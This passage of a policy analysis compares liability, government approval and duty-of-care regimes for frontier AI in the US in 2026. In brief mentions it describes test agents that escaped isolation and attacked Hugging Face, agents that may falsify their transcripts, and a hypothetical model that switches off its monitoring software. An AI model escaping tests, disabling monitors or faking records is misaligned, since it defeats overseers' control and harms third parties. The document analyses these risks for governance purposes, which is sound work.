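Some of the alleged failures are simple enough for a court to judge without understanding how models reason. It can ask why supposedly isolated agents shared a software store, or why the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The claim about misleading statements is probably even easier to judge, because the court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records.

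It is harder to decide what OpenAI should do now. The company says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. To decide whether that is enough, a judge would need to know how likely the next model is to escape and whether the new monitoring can detect agents that falsify their transcripts. Each side's experts will probably disagree, and there is little settled good practice to help the judge choose between them. Someone would also have to check compliance with any order as the models change, so the court would have to appoint a technical monitor or do much of a regulator's work itself.

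There is little sign so far that the lawsuit has changed other developers' behaviour, though three weeks is too short a time to judge its effect. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October, six weeks before California sued, that companies were starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework set out by President Trump. OpenAI had announced its own new safeguards in August. The attack, the publicity and the threat of legal action may all have contributed to these changes.

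### The case for relying on liability

The main advantage of liability is that nobody has to agree in advance on how dangerous a model is. A licensing authority and a developer might argue for months over whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Under liability, the developer acts on its own estimate and pays if the model causes harm.

It also makes use of what developers know. OpenAI's engineers can compare the costs of a better sandbox, closer monitoring and a smaller test far more easily than an official can. If the company expects to pay for the damage, it has a reason to choose the cheapest combination that works. Insurers and victims' lawyers can hire their own experts. Developers of harmless models do not have to wait for an assessor.

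General laws can also cover harms that AI legislation does not. In the EU, companies can argue that the AI Act exempts testing before release. California's Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption, so the state could sue over the Hugging Face attack even if SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

These are good reasons to keep liability for accidents that a company can pay for and investigators can trace, but much weaker reasons to make it the main safeguard against a catastrophe. The developer most likely to run a dangerous test is the one that has most underestimated the risk, and having to pay for the harm corrects that mistake only after the accident.

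Proving who caused the harm could also be difficult. In this case OpenAI admitted that the models were its own, but Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until five days after it announced the intrusion. If someone used several companies' models to plan an attack, or ran a copy of a model whose weights were public, a court might never establish which developer's failure caused the harm. Criminal law may not help either. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main federal hacking statute requires intent and that no human at OpenAI intended the attack.

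Liability also works best when companies learn from small accidents how to prevent larger ones. The Hugging Face attack was a warning that did fairly little harm, since the company could rebuild its servers and change its passwords. But one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, said it might be the last such warning. If a later accident killed thousands of people, a court could not undo the harm.

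## The US government since June 2026: approval in practice without a licensing law

No US statute requires an AI developer to get approval before it releases a model. But in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had argued this at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It argued that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, took much the same view, describing an involuntary "preapproval regime"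 as early as 26 June.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

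The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no statute as its basis and relies on the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted by the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

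According to another article in Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One worry at the time was that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The version that Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

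The order gave no formal role to CAISI, the civilian office with the most experience of testing models. CAISI had been doing this work since the Biden administration.

### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, its control over exports of sensitive technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security cited national security and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States.

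Anthropic shut off both models for everyone late that day (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It presumably could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and warned developers that they may need ways to check users' nationality.

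A company has few ways to contest such an order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these controls, exempts them from most of the court review that applies to other agency decisions. The company can appeal to a senior official in the department that issued the order, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal.

On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the two models, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. But Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

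The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model for a small group of partners only, saying that the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The geopolitical analysis company Stratfor reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default but thought it the best route to a wider release. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

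OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, which Conner argues was an implicit threat to every later model. That threat is larger than most fines. Anthropic's models were unavailable for about 18 days, while the EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of a large developer's revenue. An 18-day shutdown would therefore cost a company more in lost sales than that fine if the withdrawn models earned more than about 60% of its revenue. The government also would not have to prove that the company had broken any rule.

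### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House declined to publish it. Both June interventions therefore came before the framework existed.

On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the document (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October Conner still could not find out which models the document covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to regulators such as the EU's AI Office, which need access to American models to do their own testing.

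The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of it secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The government could keep the test questions classified and still tell developers who decides, how long a decision should take and what they can do if they disagree.

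### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
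- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that, in time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

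The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a White House task force on AI policy, is now following up the accord. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It first asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. No statute gives the SI Force power to license a model, inspect a developer or impose a fine.

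On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

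The audits could still reveal that a company's monitoring does not work, which would have been useful at OpenAI before July. But under the accord, auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are meant to do. An auditor could therefore approve a weak safeguard that works as designed, much as the state laws let a developer follow an undemanding plan. The companies also hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that made English building inspectors lenient before the Grenfell Tower fire.

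A developer that ignores its pledges may still face legal action. If it announced a safety control and never built it, a state could accuse it of misleading the public, as California has accused OpenAI.

| Step in 2026 | Legal power | What the developer has to show | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework, ordered on 2 June | President's general authority | Whether the model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold | NSA director | None published |
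| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | Not published | Commerce Department | Within the department, with very limited court review |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None cited | Not published | Unnamed officials | None, since it was a request |
| Accord, 29 September | None | That four layers of control are in place | Each company and its auditor | Not applicable |
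| Deadlines agreed on 3 December | None | That it has hired an auditor and met the other dates | Each company, with the SI Force following progress | Not applicable |

### Measured against a permissioning regime

OpenAI waited for the government's consent, so the GPT-5.6 case in practice fits HSE's definition of permissioning. The June action against Anthropic fits it more literally, because the Commerce Department required a licence, though only for exports. Compared with British offshore safety cases, the American arrangement lacks most of the rules and procedures around the decision.

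| Element | Offshore safety case | US practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Regulations and assessment principles | None |
| Reasons | Assessors put their concerns in writing | Only "national security", for Anthropic |
| Time limits | Set for the company's submission, not for HSE's decision | Up to 30 days of early access, but no known limit on how long a restriction lasts |
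| Appeal | To the Secretary of State | Within the Commerce Department for an export order, none for a request |
| Record of promised measures | The accepted safety case, which the company must follow | None made public |

The lack of time limits is the least important gap, since both American restrictions ended within three weeks. The lack of criteria is a bigger problem for any duty to reduce risk. The classified tests measure how dangerous a model's hacking abilities could be. That is a sensible way to decide which models to scrutinize, but it doesn't establish how much a developer must then spend on safeguards. A developer whose model fell below the threshold would never have to consider the $200 million safeguard from the discussion of fines, even though a British-style duty could require it. A developer whose model was above the threshold would do whatever satisfied the officials, which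 could be less than the duty requires or much more.

Secrecy also prevents good practice from spreading as it spread among fuel depots after Buncefield. Anthropic's added safeguards may have been excellent, but unless officials explain which ones mattered, OpenAI and Google cannot copy them, and inspectors cannot ask those companies why they haven't.

The missing record matters after the release. An offshore company would still have to keep its promises at that point, but no public document makes Anthropic's safeguards a condition of lifting the controls. If Anthropic removed a safeguard, the government might therefore have to restrict the models again.

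Export controls are also poorly suited to the problem. They worked in June because Anthropic cut off its American customers along with its foreign ones. A developer that could check nationality reliably might keep selling a dangerous model inside the United States. A check at release also does not prevent accidents during testing. Axios reported the approval of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and that evening OpenAI's agents began posting the messages that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

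### The argument over de facto licensing

The best argument for the government's approach is that it got results quickly. Anthropic's models were offline within a day of the order, and the company strengthened its safeguards before they came back online. California and the European Commission have responded far more slowly to the Hugging Face attack. The Center for American Progress, although strongly critical, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

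Some observers also see the current arrangement as the start of a better one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory regime would need a government test able to detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. On this view, Congress could add the criteria and appeals later.

Critics mainly object that the decisions look arbitrary. Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on Fable "chaotic". A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the system as the worst version of licensing, because officials act after a release and without any evident rule. Stratfor also objects that unpredictable restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

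The suspicion of political motives is harder to test. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration over military uses of Claude, and the Defense Department was fighting in court to label the company a supply chain risk. Conner worries that a president could favour a developer in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content. OpenAI's treatment is some evidence against simple favouritism. Its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), yet the government held back OpenAI's model too. But OpenAI went from a request to a partial launch to approval within 12 days, while Anthropic lost both models for longer. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the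 difference reflected the models' dangers or the companies' political connections.

The government's own testers may also not be independent. Staff at CAISI, now renamed CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence", have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Assessors who answer to the president's staff may struggle to clear a model those staff dislike or to hold back one they want released.

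Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Such a process need not be slow, since a British prohibition notice takes effect immediately and can still be appealed to an independent tribunal.

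## Bills in Congress: licence, power to block or duty of care

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three detailed bills that would let the government block a dangerous AI model: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. A group of senators had also discussed a duty of care, and OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed plans of their own. None of these proposals is law, and bills lapse when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in one that Democrats control.

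### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

In 2025, before this year's incidents, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have kept advanced AI systems off the interstate market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would have tested the systems.

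MONITOR instead relies on independent verification organizations. Private specialists would examine the model, and officials would decide whether to approve it. HSE's own assessors do both jobs for oil platforms. Splitting the jobs means the regulator needs fewer staff, but an official who relies on someone else's test results is less likely to notice a safeguard that the developer and the verifier both missed.

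### Government evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before its release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

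The draft would also let CAISI regulate how companies build models, by limiting how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and requiring a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

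Resident evaluators would fix a weakness of the offshore regime, in which HSE accepts a safety case without first checking it against the platform. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes placing examiners inside companies and compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. It would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level, like the biosafety levels for laboratories.

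The SAFE draft's main drawback is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. In those 18 months, five developers releasing four models a year each would release 30 models.

### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June draft that would fund CAISI through taxes and fees. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts that draft at over 250 pages. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a 74-page bill that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the draft's core. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Her version still relies on private verifiers and includes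 a power to block models, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out in detail how such a system could work. Its duties depend on a developer's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The start-up in the earlier examples, which earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion, would count only as large, so it would need an auditor to check that it followed its framework but not a verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate.

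A verifier reports to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the planned response is enough. The text does not clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations, though the department's regulations might add that requirement.

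Developers choose and pay their verifiers. To discourage leniency, the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has checked turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Victims of a catastrophe, however, could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

The July text also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are much the same as in California's SB 53. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, but lasts at most 45 days. The developer can request a hearing, at which the government must disclose its evidence and show that it is adequate. If the developer makes the request on day 10, the last day allowed, the Secretary has until day 40 to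 decide and then five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary issues no final order by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The developer can challenge the order in federal court, but it stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

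This resembles a British prohibition notice more than a licence, although a British inspector does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. It would also become the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done against Anthropic in June.

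A narrower bipartisan bill would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### The Senate's duty of care

In September three senators were negotiating a bill closer to the British general duty. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

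The senators were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would help because the main difficulty with a general duty is that the company holds nearly all the evidence. California's vetoed SB 1047 also included a duty of reasonable care, but would have left much of the argument over compliance to the courts. Under the Senate plan, an official could require a developer to show its calculations before any harm occurred.

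The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. On 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the bill appeared far from a deal.

### The companies' plans

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would have CAISI evaluate models for severe risks. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits and CAISI's evaluations, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

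Anthropic's June framework, described in the discussion of fines, included an order to halt further releases, but a draft bill that the company later circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, would make such an order much harder to obtain. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous. The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

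The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and bar the department from ever setting standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does think it has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research.

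Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had taken two of its models off the market in June without publishing reasons. But a judge who must decide every technical question afresh would face the same problem as the California court in the OpenAI case, with less help from officials. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

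Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### The proposals compared

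Hashim and colleagues do not describe appeals under MONITOR, or what would happen under SAFE if the evaluators were late.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Who assesses | Standard | Who must show what | If the regulator is late | Internal use covered? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Private verifiers; the regulator approves | Conditions for approval | Developer: that the model deserves approval | Developer waits, since release needs approval | – | – |
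| SAFE AI Act draft | Plan to release a model or use it internally | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | Developer: that the model meets them | – | Yes | Sponsors promise "due process" |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Six months since the last report, or a significant change in risk | Licensed private verifiers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer: how it will fix problems. Government: that an emergency order is justified | Model stays in use; emergency orders lapse | Yes | Hearing, then federal court |
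| Senate talks | Request from the Commerce Secretary | Undecided | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Developer: that it is taking them | Undecided | – | Federal court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Plan to release a model | CAISI | Tests still to be developed | – | Developer may release the model | – | Not needed, since CAISI cannot block |
| Anthropic's October draft | Assessment by an outside evaluator, or a petition to a court | Self-certified evaluators; a judge decides | No federal standard | Government: that the model is dangerous | Model stays in use until a court acts | Partly | A court decides from the start |

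### When the regulator is late

The rule for what happens when the regulator misses its deadline can matter more than its power to refuse approval. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine 12. If developers have to wait for a decision, eight models are in the queue after one year and 16 after two, which is 16 months' work. The regulator then comes under pressure to lower its standard, as the Building Safety Regulator did. If developers may go ahead once the deadline passes, there is no queue, but eight models a year reach the public unexamined.

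A developer could also influence which of its models went unexamined. It could submit the riskiest one when the regulator was busiest, or answer questions slowly as the deadline approached. Pausing the deadline until the developer replies would prevent it from benefiting from slow answers, but not from a well-timed submission.

The rule also affects how much money the regulator is likely to get. If companies cannot sell a model until an official has examined it, they have a reason to ask Congress for more officials. If they can sell it without that examination, they may prefer an understaffed regulator. A future Congress that disliked the law could disable it by cutting the regulator's budget, without repealing it.

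OpenAI's rule has a reasonable defence, since a company should not lose months of sales because the government failed to hire enough people. But approval that arrives automatically on a fixed date is in effect a notice period. It restrains a developer only if officials can finish their work in time and then stop the release, and OpenAI's plan would give CAISI no power to stop a release.

The July FRONTIER text has a less obvious version of the problem. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for new clients. If the department never licensed such a verifier, the duty to hire one would never begin.

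A law could set different rules for different models, much as Britain makes new chemical sites wait for the regulator's conclusions but lets existing ones keep operating. The developer of a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait for the regulator's decision, while a minor update could go ahead after 30 days. The law might allow the regulator one extension if it gave written reasons. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would guarantee time for an examination, but if developers could proceed once it expired, it would leave the same gap as OpenAI's rule.

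Developers can also get round a rule that covers only releases. A company waiting for approval could still use the model internally, where it might escape from a test or help build a more dangerous successor. SAFE's tests before internal use would reduce that risk.

### How close the proposals come to reasonable practicability

The Senate's duty of care comes closest in form to a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. It would state a general goal, leave the method to the developer and let an official demand proof. The reported terms do not include a gross disproportion test, so the $200 million safeguard from the discussion of fines would probably remain optional, as it would have under SB 1047. Enforcing the duty would also require assessors who could judge the proof.

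FRONTIER has the most precise test, but it makes the wrong comparison for this purpose. The test in the July text is whether a model's total benefits outweigh its total catastrophic risk, whereas the British test is whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If all the revenue comes from one model, and customers value the model at no more than they pay for it, the benefits are 500 times the expected harm. The developer would pass FRONTIER's test without the $200 million safeguard, and even without a $1 million safeguard that halved the risk.

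Read literally, the test would let this developer accept an almost 50% chance of the accident each year, because a 50% chance of a $100 billion loss is an expected loss of $50 billion. The definition doesn't rule out this reading, though officials would surely object to a verifier who applied it. Congress could fix this by adding the British test as a second condition.

SAFE is stronger on enforcement. Its evaluators could look for missing safeguards inside the company, and CAISI could write a standard based on reasonable practicability. Without such a standard, a developer would have no duty to go beyond the published requirements, even if a cheap extra measure became available the next day. MONITOR's licence would put the regulator in a strong position to demand safeguards, but the law would also have to specify how much safety the developer must provide. A British-style regime would need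 the Senate's general duty with a gross disproportion test added, and either MONITOR's approval or SAFE's evaluators to enforce it.

### The case against licensing

Opponents argue that a licence protects established companies from competition. The July bill's supporters took this concern seriously, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, mentions sparing developers "unnecessary federal red tape". Delay may be a bigger barrier than paperwork. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year would spend about $330 million during a 60-day wait, with little revenue to cover it, while an established developer could keep selling its existing models. Financial thresholds exempt some newcomers, but they also leave a dangerous model unexamined if its developer is small.

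Delay also keeps useful models from the public. But if every model waits 30 days, each is released a month later and still has as long on the market before its successor arrives. Developers lose more when they cannot predict the wait, or when foreign competitors do not have to wait. A firm limit on the regulator's time would make the wait more predictable, which is why it is so hard to settle what should happen when the regulator is late.

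The most political objection is regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since large developers can afford lawyers and are helping to write the rules. But OpenAI's blueprint would let developers release models without approval, and Anthropic's October draft would make the government prove its case in court. If these companies expected a strict licence to protect them from competitors, they would presumably have asked for one. They have more often tried to shape a weaker law, which is also a form of capture.

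A weak federal law could do further harm by replacing stronger state laws. Supporters of the July bill wanted uniform rules instead of what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, though the Senate plan would override state AI laws.

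The most difficult objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well enough. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests "don't exist yet" and a paid market would attract people to develop them. That may be the quickest way to build expertise, but private verifiers would start out knowing no more than officials. Until the tests improve, many cases will depend on who has the burden of proof. If nobody can show whether a model is safe, MONITOR would keep it off the market, while Anthropic's draft would allow it to stay there.

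## One AI developer under the three models

The developer from the earlier examples, with a turnover of $50 billion, has trained a new model and wants to sell it as an agent that works unsupervised for days. During testing, engineers find that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. A second monitor on separate machines would halve the chance of a disaster but cost $200 million a year. The managers would rather leave it out.

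In the discussion of fines, a $200 million safeguard halved a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and it was required under a disproportion factor of 10. The managers now say that the chance without the second monitor is only 1 in 10,000. Halving that would be worth $5 million a year, so the cost would be 40 times the benefit and the developer could refuse to add the monitor. It would have to add the monitor if the chance were above 1 in 2,500, so the decision depends on the developer's own estimate.

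The calculation is even less stable for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on AI safety cases, says that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite, and suggests that the ALARP principle eases the problem. The principle can do that only if somebody puts a finite value on the loss. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. Halving a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of that is worth $40 million a year, so at a factor of 10 the developer would have to add the second monitor. If the chance were one in a trillion, halving it would be worth only $40,000 a year, and the developer would not have to add the monitor. Nobody can tell those two risks apart, so a regulator would have to rely on what other developers do.

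### The same decision three times

The middle column follows the EU's rules, under which a developer can release a model without waiting for a reply.

| | Acceptance | Examined report | General duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must explain the omission | Months before release | Around the time of release | When an inspector or court asks |
| Who reads the explanation | An assessor who has to reach a decision | An official who need not reply | An inspector, then perhaps a judge |
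| Risk of a wrong estimate | A delayed release | Questions, then perhaps a fine or restrictions | A notice or prosecution, if somebody finds the breach |
| Risk of saying nothing | Refusal if the assessor notices, prosecution if the omission was deliberate | A fine for misleading information, if somebody notices | Usually none until an inspection or accident |

Under acceptance, the developer has to list the second monitor among the measures it considered and explain why it rejected it. The assessor can ask how the developer arrived at the figure of 1 in 10,000 and delay the release until it gets a convincing answer. If the model would add 10% to turnover, each month of delay costs about $417 million in lost sales, which is more than the second monitor costs over two years. The developer would probably agree to add the monitor even if its estimate were right. An acceptance regime can therefore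 make companies buy unnecessary safeguards as well as necessary ones.

With an examined report, the developer writes much the same argument, but the AI model earns money while an official reads the report. If the official takes a year to challenge the estimate, the developer has saved $200 million. Hiding the weakness is riskier for the developer, because the engineers' test records would show that the report was misleading. The developer's safest course is to mention the weakness but play it down.

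Under a general duty, the developer doesn't have to send anyone an explanation. If an inspector asks for one, the developer must prove that the second monitor was not reasonably practicable, and an estimate produced only after the inspector called will look weak. But on the earlier figures, the second monitor would be worth buying only if the developer expected a yearly chance of about 13% or more of receiving the maximum EU fine.

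Managers may also prefer not to find out about weaknesses. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, warns that a company could be exposed to negligence claims if Britain's AI Security Institute tells it about a new risk. Companies might then stop volunteering their models for tests. Ignorance is less of an excuse under the British duty, because a company should have looked for practicable measures itself.

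Rivals' practices could matter a great deal in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers who publicly commit to safety standards strengthen the case that those standards amount to reasonable care. If two rivals already ran a second monitor, this developer would struggle to argue that running one was impracticable.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out four general factors for choosing between safety rules in advance and liability afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

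Liability has an advantage here because it leaves the decision to the developer, who knows most. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to keep knowing more than regulators even if they have to share information, since some of what their staff know is hard to convey. But a developer can know its model well without knowing the chance of a catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely. A regulator may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as classified intelligence about hackers or the test results of rival companies.

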